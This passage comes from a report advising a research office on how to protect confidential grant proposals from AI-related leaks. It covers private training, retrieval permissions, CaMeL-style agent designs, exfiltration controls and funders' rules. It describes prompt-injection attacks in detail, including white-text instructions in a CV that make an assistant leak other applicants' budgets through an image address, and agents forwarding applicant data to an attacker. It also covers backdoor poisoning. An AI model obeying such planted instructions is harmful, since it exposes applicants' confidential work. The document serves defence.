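Differential privacy is less useful against poisoning that changes what a model does. It limits the effect of one poisoned item according to a parameter ε, but the limit for k items is kε. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, a guarantee of ε = 1 weakens to ε = 250.

### The cost in accuracy

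VaultGemma is the best-documented attempt at a fully private language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained its one billion weights on 2,048 of Google's chips, using a collection of 13 trillion tokens. To test for memorisation, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

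The table compares its scores on three standard tests with those of Google's ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinarily trained models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 slightly exaggerates how much usefulness private training loses, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training recipe.

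VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on. If the office fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, the proposals would have no formal protection. Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model protects the proposals but not the text the supplier used to train it.

Fine-tuning needs less data than training from scratch, but private fine-tuning can still make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles on given subjects and had another model check each claim against the original article. All the test articles were newer than GPT-J's original training data.

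| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most of the gain from fine-tuning. The differences look small because that gain was small, and the result for AI articles at ε = 16 could be due to chance. Human checkers found a clearer gap. In the more accurate half of a sample of AI articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

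Ramesh and colleagues found that private models made up false facts, rather than leaving out rare ones as they had expected, apparently because noise spreads the probability over more possible next words. A fact also had to appear several times before a private model learned it. This would be a serious fault in an assistant that summarises proposals, because almost every important fact appears in only one file.

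A scoring model should lose less performance, because it needs general patterns rather than the details of one proposal, but none of these tests measured that. Researchers are also trying to reduce the loss. For example, *DP-SelFT* (2026) applies the noisy updates only to selected layers of the model, and chooses those layers using artificial data so that the choice reveals less about the training records.

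### Cleaning and checking what goes in

Removing duplicates is probably the best value of the cheaper measures, because models memorise repeated text more readily. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend software that also finds near-duplicates, which differ only in formatting, abbreviations or small errors. The software could also catch an attacker's copies of a target record. If the copies have different scores, a member of staff should find out why before the software discards any. Deduplication doesn't protect a passage that appears only once, because the model still trains on it in every pass over the data.

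Checking where a base model came from protects mainly against impostors. The publisher can post a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters it. The office calculates the hash of its download and compares the two. It can do the same for its training data, and stop a training run if the data has changed since staff approved it. The agencies also advise asking suppliers to certify that their models contain no data known to be compromised.

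A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. The hash will still match if the publisher built in a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Testing the model is a weak second defence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed existing methods and found that most look for a trigger inside ordinary inputs, while their own trigger was a separate instruction that the customer would never see. NIST cites work showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack.

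Screening tries to find poisoned items before training. One method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, and others look for items unlike the rest. According to NIST, screening works better when poison makes up a large share of the data, and it can miss stealthy attacks. Some standard methods failed to detect clean-label poison, which has correct labels. For a funder, false alarms may matter as much as missed poison, because a highly original proposal is also unlike the rest, and removing it would teach the model to expect conventional work.

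The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. This looks unreliable, because the later study by Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work, however much clean text there was. Limiting how many items one contributor can add would be more useful.

### Limiting what the model learns and shows

Excluding applicants' text from the training loss should do little harm to a scoring model's performance. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a backdoored model trained this way leaked less than a clean model trained in the usual way. Its replies matched the private queries by 5.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for the clean model.

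This does not stop membership inference, which relies on how well the model predicts the score. Reviewers' comments also remain exposed if the office trains a model to write such comments.

Hiding confidence scores makes membership inference harder, but NIST notes that researchers have built attacks that need only the predicted label. Limits on the number of queries slow attackers down, but a determined one can get round them, for instance by using several accounts.

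### Measuring leakage

An institution can test its own model by planting *canaries*, made-up records that are easy to identify. For example, it writes 1,000 canaries, includes a random half in the training data, and then attacks the finished model to see how well the attack can tell which ones were included. NIST recommends such audits even for private training, as a check on the theory.

The result gives a lower limit on ε. Rearranging the earlier cap gives

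ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If an audit reliably finds 7% of the planted records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε is at least ln 70, or about 4.2. A supplier who promised ε = 1 has therefore made a mistake, perhaps in the code.

A good audit result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because a stronger attack might do better. Small audits are also imprecise. With 500 unused canaries, one false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, so the audit cannot measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Planting 500 invented proposals among 5,000 real ones could also distort the scores. The office could avoid this by training a separate copy of the model in the same way, planting the invented proposals only in that copy's training data, and deleting the copy after the test.

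### Removing a record after training

NIST divides *machine unlearning*, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model, into two kinds. Exact methods retrain the model without the record, either from scratch or from a version saved before the record was used. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to cancel the record's influence, which takes less computing but gives a weaker guarantee.

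Exact removal is practical for a small fine-tuned model. If the office already retrains every year, it can leave out withdrawn proposals each time, as long as it starts from the original base model rather than last year's version. It must also delete earlier model versions and backups, as well as any resubmissions or near-copies of the withdrawn proposals. Retraining does not affect copies of the model that others already have. It may also draw attention to the missing record, since an attacker with both versions can compare their answers.

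### A choice for the research office

The office should first find out whether it needs a fine-tuned scoring model. It can use the base model, without fine-tuning, to score a sample of past proposals against the written criteria, then compare the results with its reviewers' scores. If the fine-tuned model is only slightly better at finding weak proposals, the improvement does not justify keeping traces of 5,000 confidential files in the model's weights.

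If fine-tuning is clearly better, ordinary training is a reasonable choice while the model stays inside the office. The office should use a version of the model that outputs only a score, remove duplicates and personal details from the archive, and download the base model from its original publisher. Staff need to see only which proposals the model flags as weak. The weights need the same protection as the proposals, because anyone who stole them could bypass every limit on outputs. Yearly retraining can exclude withdrawn records, and an audit with planted records would show whether leakage is growing.

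The case for differential privacy is much stronger once outsiders can use the model, for example if the office shares it with another funder or shows applicants detailed scores. The office should then train a differentially private version with the applicant as the protected unit, aiming for a total ε of about 1 or 2 across all the versions it releases. With so few proposals, that version may be too inaccurate to use, in which case the office should keep the ordinary model to itself.

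## Which defences protect files that the system can open?

The research office can protect proposals that an assistant opens by controlling which files reach the model, what the model can do after reading them, and where the output can go. Ordinary software can enforce these limits even if a hidden instruction takes over the model. Detecting the instruction is less dependable, because a detector has to recognise every new attack. The office cannot protect the proposals by adding noise or leaving them out, as it can with training records, because the assistant has to read them in plain text to answer questions about them.

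### Checking permissions before the search

*Permission-aware retrieval* applies the user's own permissions before any text reaches the model. A typical version has four steps:

1. The user signs in, and the software takes the user's identity from the login rather than from anything typed into the chat.
2. The software looks up which proposals the user may read.
3. It searches only the passages from those proposals.
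4. Before adding a passage to the prompt, it checks the original record to confirm that the user may still read it.

Suppose a reviewer is assessing 12 of the office's 5,000 proposals, which hold 480 of its 200,000 passages. If the software searched the whole archive and then removed the passages the reviewer isn't allowed to see, the ten nearest passages might all belong to other applicants, and the assistant would have nothing to answer with. The reviewer might also infer from an empty result that someone else had proposed something similar. Searching only the 480 passages avoids both problems.

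The last step is an object-level access check, which the office needs because permissions change. If the reviewer declares a conflict of interest with the chemist, the portal may withdraw access at once while the search index keeps the old permission until its next update. The check must also cover every other route to the text, including stored answers and any tool that opens files. Xu and colleagues list two published systems that build such checks into retrieval. AC-RAG applies detailed permissions to whatever the search finds. Retrieval Pivot, which is for stores that link facts from different documents, checks permission each time the search follows a link.

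An assistant can bypass users' file permissions if it searches with its own account and that account can open everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible. The US Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety* advises research teams to give an agent its own limited identity instead of a person's full account, so that administrators can trace the agent's actions and cut off its access separately. Together, these rules would let the assistant open a file only if the user may read it and the current task requires it.

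Telling the model not to reveal other applicants' files makes a leak less likely, but nobody can say in advance by how much. The Department of Energy warns that a prompt like "never delete files" is not an access control. The model receives such an instruction in the same prompt as the confidential passages and the attacker's text, and all of them influence its answer. The SECRET attack, for example, extracted a large part of a document store despite an instruction of this kind.

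An access check is done by a program that tests whether the user may open the record, however the question is worded. If the program refuses, the text never reaches the model, so no question can make the model reveal it. The check is also easier to test, because a tester can request a forbidden record and see whether the server refuses, but can never try every question that might make a model reveal one.

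### One applicant at a time

Permission checks do not help when an honest member of staff is allowed to read every file and one of those files contains hidden instructions. The office can limit the damage by giving the model only one applicant's material at a time and clearing its memory before the next. Instructions hidden in one proposal then cannot make the model disclose another applicant's material, because the model has no access to it.

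Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to CV screening. In the unsafe version, one model reads all the CVs together, so an applicant's CV can contain a hidden request to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. In the safer version, a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software then sorts the results. An applicant can still dishonestly raise their own score, but cannot lower anyone else's.

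The fixed fields matter because free text could carry the attack to the next model. If the first model could write a paragraph about each CV, an instruction hidden in a CV could make the model copy that instruction into the paragraph. A field that accepts only a number from 0 to 50 cannot hold an instruction.

Comparing applicants is harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest explaining why one candidate ranks above another with a template, such as "X has Y more years of experience", written by a model that never sees the CVs. Separate models extract the numbers from each CV, and a program subtracts them and fills in the template. This works for simple facts, but a funder may want to know whether two proposals contain the same idea, and a short list of fields is unlikely to capture that. For such comparisons, the office would have to put both applicants' texts in one prompt and rely on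 other protections.

### Separating reading from acting

An agent needs further limits because it can act on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe several designs that achieve this to different degrees.

The simplest defence lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. For example, a help desk for applicants could use a model to match each question to one of 20 prepared pages. Because the model never reads files, text hidden in them cannot affect it, but it also cannot summarise a proposal.

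A more flexible agent plans its actions before it opens a file. Suppose a staff member asks it to email a summary of proposal 4127 to the panel chair. The agent commits to three actions: open the proposal, summarise it and email the summary to the chair's address in the staff directory. Hidden text in the proposal cannot add a search for other files or a second recipient, but it can still change the summary's content, because the agent has to read the proposal to summarise it.

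The *dual-LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answer by a label, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software replaces the label with the answer when it sends an email.

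Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, develops this design further. The privileged model writes a short computer program for the whole task, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter also records where each piece of data came from and can check, before each action, whether the data may go where the action would send it. The office could set a rule that text from a proposal may go only to people with permission to read it. This rule would matter if the agent had to take an email address from the proposal, since an applicant could then choose the destination without changing the program.

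### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives tasks to several others. They tried to inject instructions 949 times for each of five models at each level of protection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with protected messages between agents |
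|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they tried.

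The attacks that still succeeded under ordinary CaMeL came through messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. One agent fetched the records and a coordinating agent had them summarised, and the planted instruction changed neither agent's plan. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

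All three agents were using CaMeL correctly, but untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. The improved version sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks any request whose instructions contain anything taken from a file.

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, it lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the privileged model must write its program before seeing any data, so it can't add a step if something unexpected happens. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for another, and the program continued anyway.

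These figures understate how much usefulness is lost under full protection, because Peters-Gill and colleagues set no rules about where data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halves its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss for another system that plans first. Its data-flow rules stopped the four attacks out of 949 that had still succeeded, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The rules blocked about half of all plans, typically because a plan used text from an untrusted source in a more sensitive action. A funder's agent would often need to do this, for instance to copy an applicant's budget into an official record.

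CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a public marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a confidential budget is below £80,000. If the marker stays at "yes", CaMeL still treats it as public, although it now reveals that the budget is at least £80,000. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the way CaMeL retries a failed program. Whether a security rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. At one fact per attempt, 17 attempts could be enough to reveal any whole-pound budget up to £131,071. Both leaks need a particular kind of program, so an applicant would find them hard to exploit.

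The loss of usefulness may be avoidable. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a programming language whose data-flow guarantees they had proved by computer. With its rules always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's rules off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They tested it only on banking, so it is unclear how well it would suit an office that works mainly with long documents.

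### Marking applicants' text as data

A cheaper approach uses one model and marks off the applicant's text inside the prompt. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) places each CV between special markers and tells the model never to follow instructions found there. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the CV so an applicant cannot end the marked section early.

Barach compared this with three kinds of filtering: removing text that a web browser would not display, undoing tricks with unusual characters, and deleting phrases that look like instructions. The test used 72 invented CVs with planted instructions, and an attack counted as successful only if it changed the screening result.

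| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers only | 0% |
| Markers and all three filters | 0% |

The result for the markers is weak evidence about real models. Barach used a simulated screener, written to obey instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so the markers were bound to work. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect them only partly, but still concludes that separation works better than filtering. The experiment cannot show that, because the ranking depends on the screener respecting the markers fully. It does show that an attacker can get past filters by rephrasing instructions, as the filters left 12 of the 72 attacks working.

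Markers are still worth using because they add only about 55 tokens to each prompt and need no special training. But they depend on the model's behaviour, whereas CaMeL's interpreter enforces its limits in ordinary software. ResumeShield also does not yet handle PDFs, the format of many CVs and proposals.

### Blocking the ways out

If an injected instruction takes control of a model that has confidential text in its prompt, the office can still stop the text from leaving. The simplest measure is to show answers as plain text. If staff need images, the software can load only images stored on the office's own servers. It should also turn off automatic link previews and show the full address of any link before a person follows it. These rules must cover saved documents and email drafts as well as the chat, because the Notion attack leaked data through an image in an edited document.

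The office should also restrict which outside addresses its servers can contact. The Department of Energy calls blocking unexpected outbound connections one of the most effective controls against data theft. A list of approved destinations is safer than a list of banned ones, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. The restriction must cover the browser too, since it makes its own connections from the user's computer. Data can still leak through an approved site if strangers can open accounts there and read what the agent posts.

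Some agents do need to send things out, and for those the office can require approval first. The approval has to come before the action takes effect and show exactly what will happen. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that enforces this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending a proposal to the panel chair. It refers to the file by a code and never receives the full text.
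2. Trusted software adds the user's identity and records the exact recipient, file version and other details.
3. A set of rules approves or refuses that exact request. For risky actions, the user may also have to confirm.
4. A separate program checks that the request hasn't changed and that the approval is recent and unused. Only then does it fetch the file and send it.

If hidden text makes the agent change the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches the approved one and the program refuses to send it. In tests with GPT-4o mini, an older model, this check cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

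Approving actions does not by itself keep files confidential. Ma and Schmid also measured how often private data leaked into final answers or messages between agents. An unprotected system leaked in 94% of cases and SecureClaw in 3%. Faramesh, another defence in the comparison, leaked as often as the unprotected system, although it stopped every attack in a separate test of harmful actions. SecureClaw did better because it keeps the full files away from the model.

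The model still needs some information to plan with, so SecureClaw gives it a summary of each file, with up to eight fields of at most 512 characters each. A single field can hold about 80 words, which is enough to reveal the main idea of a research proposal. The office would need to leave descriptions of the research out of these summaries.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Software can remove such characters before it shows the approval request. The Department of Energy advises keeping approval requests rare enough that people read them, and tightening the agent's permissions if they don't. The office might require approval for every email to an outside address but not for every search.

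### Detecting hidden text

Detectors can catch some doctored files before a model reads them. For CVs and proposals, the most useful clue is a difference between what a person sees on the page and what the software extracts. In their CV study, Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors that look for this difference. HCD starts with suspicious formatting, while VDA compares pictures of the pages with the extracted text.

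About 14% of HCD's alarms and 7% of VDA's were false. Zhang and colleagues' hand checks imply that HCD found about 94% of the CVs with deliberately hidden text and VDA found about 77%. The true rates could be lower, because both detectors may have missed some of the same CVs.

Proposals may be harder to check than CVs. About a quarter of the CVs in one dataset were left out of the comparison, mainly because VDA timed out, often on documents of more than 20 pages. A 10,000-word proposal with figures could easily be that long. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would take more requests to the model.

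An office can avoid much of this work by giving the model only the text that a person can see, as Barach recommends for any screening system. With a PDF, software can turn each page into an image and read the words from it, which leaves out white text on a white background. The software will sometimes misread a formula or table, and it will still pick up an instruction printed in ordinary type.

Classifiers, which judge the wording rather than the formatting, did much worse on the same CVs. Two missed nearly all the hidden text, and a third, DataSentinel, flagged nearly every file. If ten of 1,000 uploads contained hidden text, staff using DataSentinel would have to check about 970 files to find nine of the ten, at the same rates.

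ResumeShield's own detector found 68 of the 72 doctored CVs and raised no false alarms on 32 clean ones. However, a detector that wrongly flags 9% of clean files would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on a sample that small. The four CVs it missed all contained reworded instructions in plain view. Barach argues that attackers face a dilemma, because hidden text triggers one detector, while a recruiter can notice visible text. The argument is persuasive for a two-page CV but less so for a long proposal, where few people would read every line of an appendix.

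Determined attackers have defeated many published detectors, and Garby and colleagues call the contest between attackers and defenders an arms race. Test results can hide this weakness. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defences for retrieval systems and found that few had tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked.

The office should therefore treat an alarm as a reason for a person to look at the file, and never reject an applicant automatically.

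### Ordinary security

None of these measures helps if a thief can sign in as a member of staff. The office should require a second proof of identity at login, such as a security key, and close accounts when people leave or a test ends. McHire's forgotten test account stayed open for about six years. OWASP points out that customers who rent a hosted model are still responsible for securing their own applications, including user accounts, retrieved data and tool permissions.

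Limits on requests can slow down someone copying the archive. Copying it would take at least 20,000 questions, so a limit of 100 a day would stretch the theft over more than six months. The same limit would not protect the chemist's proposal, which an attacker could in principle extract with four questions. A limit on how many applicants' files one account can open would detect some thefts sooner, although it would have to allow for busy periods.

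Logs let the office find out what a thief saw, but they can also become another copy of the proposals. One log could record who made each request, which files the software opened, what it refused and which outside addresses it contacted. The office could keep this log for a year, since intruders were inside Turnitin's systems for nearly eight weeks. A second log, used for fixing faults, would hold full prompts and answers, and the office could delete it after a few days. Someone also has to read the logs, and the Department of Energy recommends alerts for refused actions and unexpected destinations.

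Keeping files for less time also reduces what a thief can take. When the office no longer needs a proposal, it should delete the file along with its passages, embeddings and stored answers. Copies will stay in backups for longer unless the backups have their own deletion date.

The office can test its access checks with two applicant accounts. A tester signs in as one applicant and tries to open the other applicant's file through the website, the programming interface and the assistant. The tester then uploads a harmless file with a hidden instruction to contact an address the office controls, and checks whether a request arrives there. The Department of Energy advises repeating such tests after any important change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the document store. It also recommends having a way to stop an agent without relying on the model, such as cancelling the agent's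 credentials.

Outside testers may find flaws that the office's own staff overlook, though Paradox.ai's penetration tests missed both of McHire's flaws. Testing tools need checking too. The popular tool Promptfoo sends usage data to its maker by default and can generate attacks through an outside service. The Department of Energy tells teams to turn these features off unless their project has approved the service for its data.

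### Tracing a CV through the office

Suppose the research office's assistant can search the archive, open files and display images in its answers. A rival applies for a grant and attaches a CV. In white text at the bottom, the rival has written instructions for the model to find proposals on battery recycling and put their budgets and methods into the address of an image on the rival's website. A staff member who is allowed to read every proposal asks the assistant to summarise the rival's career.

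| Stage | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the text | The software extracts the white text with the rest of the CV | The software reads only what appears on the page, so the white text disappears |
| Reading the CV | The model that reads the CV can also search the archive | A model with no tools reads this CV and nothing else |
| Opening other files | The search succeeds because the staff member may read everything | The software refuses, because this task covers only the rival's application |
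| Showing the answer | The browser loads the image and sends the chemist's budget and methods to the rival | The answer appears as plain text |

Without the defences, the theft is complete as soon as the answer appears, and the staff member may see only a normal summary and a broken image. The defences stop this particular attack at the first stage by keeping the hidden text from reaching the model.

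A more careful rival might print the instruction in ordinary type among 12 pages of publications, where the software would extract it and a detector might miss it. The model that reads the CV could then try to follow the instruction, but the theft would fail because the model has no search tool and no other applicant's text in its prompt. If a programming mistake had left the search tool connected, the access check would still refuse the request for the chemist's proposal, because the summary doesn't require it.

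The office would have less protection if the staff member asked for a comparison of the rival's proposal and the chemist's. The task would require both files, and the model might have to read them together to judge whether their ideas overlap. An instruction in the rival's proposal could then make the model copy the chemist's text into its answer. The plain-text display and the block on outside connections would keep that answer inside the office. If the staff member then asked the agent to email the comparison to the rival, the rule on where proposal text may go should block the email. If it didn't, the approval screen would be the last chance to notice what the message contained.

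Even when nothing leaks, the hidden instruction can distort the summary of the rival's own career. Staff who rely on that summary to judge the application should also read the CV.

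## What do laws and funders' rules require?

No law requires the research office to use differential privacy or to strip hidden text from CVs. Funders' confidentiality rules mostly govern where people may put a proposal. European law requires systems to be secure but lets the institution choose the defences.

### Rules for reviewers

Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, has banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) explains that nobody can guarantee where such tools send data, who sees it or what happens to it later. Reviewers and members of NIH's advisory councils must sign an agreement that includes the ban. NIH may make an exception for accessibility software if the reviewer asks first. NIH's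 *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban.

US agencies' official documents now call AI "super intelligence" under NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so newer versions of the rule may use that term. The definition still covers ordinary prediction software.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, restricts reviewers' use of AI for two separate reasons. Under the ERC document *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), a reviewer who pastes a proposal into ChatGPT breaches confidentiality because the text reaches an outside company. Getting a summary from a model on the reviewer's own computer discloses nothing, but it still breaks the rules because understanding the proposal is the reviewer's job. NIH's ban also has no exception for local models, although its stated reason would hardly apply to them.

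UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* similarly lets assessors use AI only to polish the language of a review, and they may not enter any part of the application into the tool. If UKRI upholds a misconduct allegation, it can reject the person's own applications, bar them from applying or reviewing, and reclaim unspent grant money.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a narrower ban. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" AI tools, and treats anything uploaded outside NSF's firewall as entering the public domain. NSF has since extended its definition of research misconduct to include fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, including while reviewing proposals. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct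 guidelines on using AI*, the change applies to awards made from 8 December 2025.

These rules govern people's conduct but don't secure the systems that hold the proposals. The OpenReview flaw would have revealed ICLR reviewers' names even if every reviewer had obeyed such rules. The rules also depend on reviewers' honesty, because a funder can rarely see what a reviewer pastes into a chatbot at home.

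The ERC comes closest to setting a security standard. It lets a reviewer upload a proposal to a university's internal AI system only if the university's contracts rule out storage by the provider, use for training, and access by unauthorised people or systems. Even then, the reviewer may not ask the system to summarise or judge the proposal.

### Funders' own tools

Several funders that restrict reviewers from putting applications into AI systems have begun doing so themselves. In December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown and large staff cuts, NSF (2025) told its programme officers to make the most of automated review tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review.

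NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* lists tools that would create several of the copies discussed earlier. Two are still in development. One is a small language model trained on past computer-science proposals to sort new ones by budget area, and the other searches for earlier versions of a resubmitted proposal. A pilot compares embeddings of proposal summaries to measure how much NSF's programmes overlap. NSF plans to run its tools for summarising and comparing documents entirely behind its firewall, which keeps the text away from outside suppliers. The firewall would not protect against an employee with too much access or a hidden instruction in a proposal.

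ARPA-H, a US health research agency in the same government department as NIH, is using language models to organise and summarise short versions of proposals in two programmes. Its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* promises that human experts will make every decision, and calls the tools secure but doesn't explain what protects them. Its *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* announces a similar pilot.

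British funders changed their position in June 2026. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, seven organisations, including UKRI and Cancer Research UK, still forbid reviewers to put confidential applications into generative AI, but the funders may now process applications themselves with "enterprise data protected" tools. The statement describes these tools only as assessed for security and safety. The tests on Notion and Rovo showed that business products can also have serious flaws.

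In the same statement, the funders promise that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. It is unclear whether the promise covers networks that a signatory funds but doesn't run, such as CRANE, whose AI rejections came to light three months later. UKRI itself plans a more cautious step, a trial with the UK Metascience Unit that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made (UKRI). No applicant can lose a grant through the trial, but a new system will still process old proposals, so UKRI will need to protect and eventually delete any copies.

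### Nine questions for research teams

The US Department of Energy gives more practical guidance to teams in its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. It tells them to answer nine questions before connecting data or tools, and not to proceed until they can. In shortened form, the questions are:

1. What data will the system receive, and who owns it?
2. Has someone approved this exact service for that data?
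3. What can the system see, including embeddings, memory and logs?
4. What can it change, run or send?
5. Does it combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out?
6. What scientific errors could it make?
7. Which actions need a person's approval?
8. How will the team stop it and recover?
9. Whom will the team contact if something goes wrong?

The second question helps catch the common mistake of treating permission to use a model as permission to send it any file. The terms for the same model can also differ between accounts, so the department tells teams to check the particular connection, how long the supplier keeps data, how it deletes data and whether it trains on the data it receives. Outputs may need protection too, since a summary of a confidential proposal can be as sensitive as the proposal.

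If data leaks, the department's first steps are to stop the system without relying on the model, prevent further actions, cancel exposed credentials and preserve the evidence before cleaning up. The team then reports the incident and waits for a review before restarting. The research office, for example, would save the logs before deleting a doctored CV. The department's page does not replace legal duties or an institution's own rules, and a team could give poor answers to all nine questions.

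### When a trained model counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects information about identifiable people, which can include the content of an application as well as the name on it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a named chemist's proposal and its reviews probably qualify as personal data.

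Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, notes that the duty applies both when an institution designs an AI system and when it uses one. Article 32 mentions encryption and regular testing as examples, but doesn't prescribe a defence against poisoning or inversion.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so an institution might argue that a trained model contains only numbers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this argument in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests:

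- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both tests take into account all the means that the institution or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects regulators to look at how well a model resists known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data. A successful attack is therefore legal evidence, and the office can hardly claim that its model is anonymous if someone recovers applicants' details from it by a practical method.

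The office would then need a lawful basis for keeping and sharing the model, as it does for the files. Theft of the weights could be a data breach, and an applicant's request for erasure could cover the model. If the training was unlawful, regulators can impose fines or order the institution to delete the model.

The Board did not set a numerical limit for "insignificant", so neither an attack's true-positive rate nor a value of ε is enough to show that a model meets the standard. An audit that finds nothing supports the office's case but doesn't prove it. A model that only employees can query may need less resistance to attack than one open to the public, though the office must consider how likely theft is.

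The tests concern people whose data trained the model, so a regulator would need to know whether an attack works better on them than on people whose data was not used, as in the warfarin comparison.

The Opinion guides EU regulators but is not a law. It does not bind Britain's regulator, which applies a separate version of the GDPR.

### Reporting a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An attacker who changed applicants' stored scores to poison a model would therefore cause a breach even if no data leaked. The table compares the GDPR's reporting duties with those of the US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which covers colleges that handle student loans and aid.

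| Rule | Whom the institution must tell | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The privacy regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | Without undue delay | When the risk to them is high |
| Safeguards Rule | The Federal Trade Commission | 30 days after discovery | When unencrypted information about at least 500 customers is involved |

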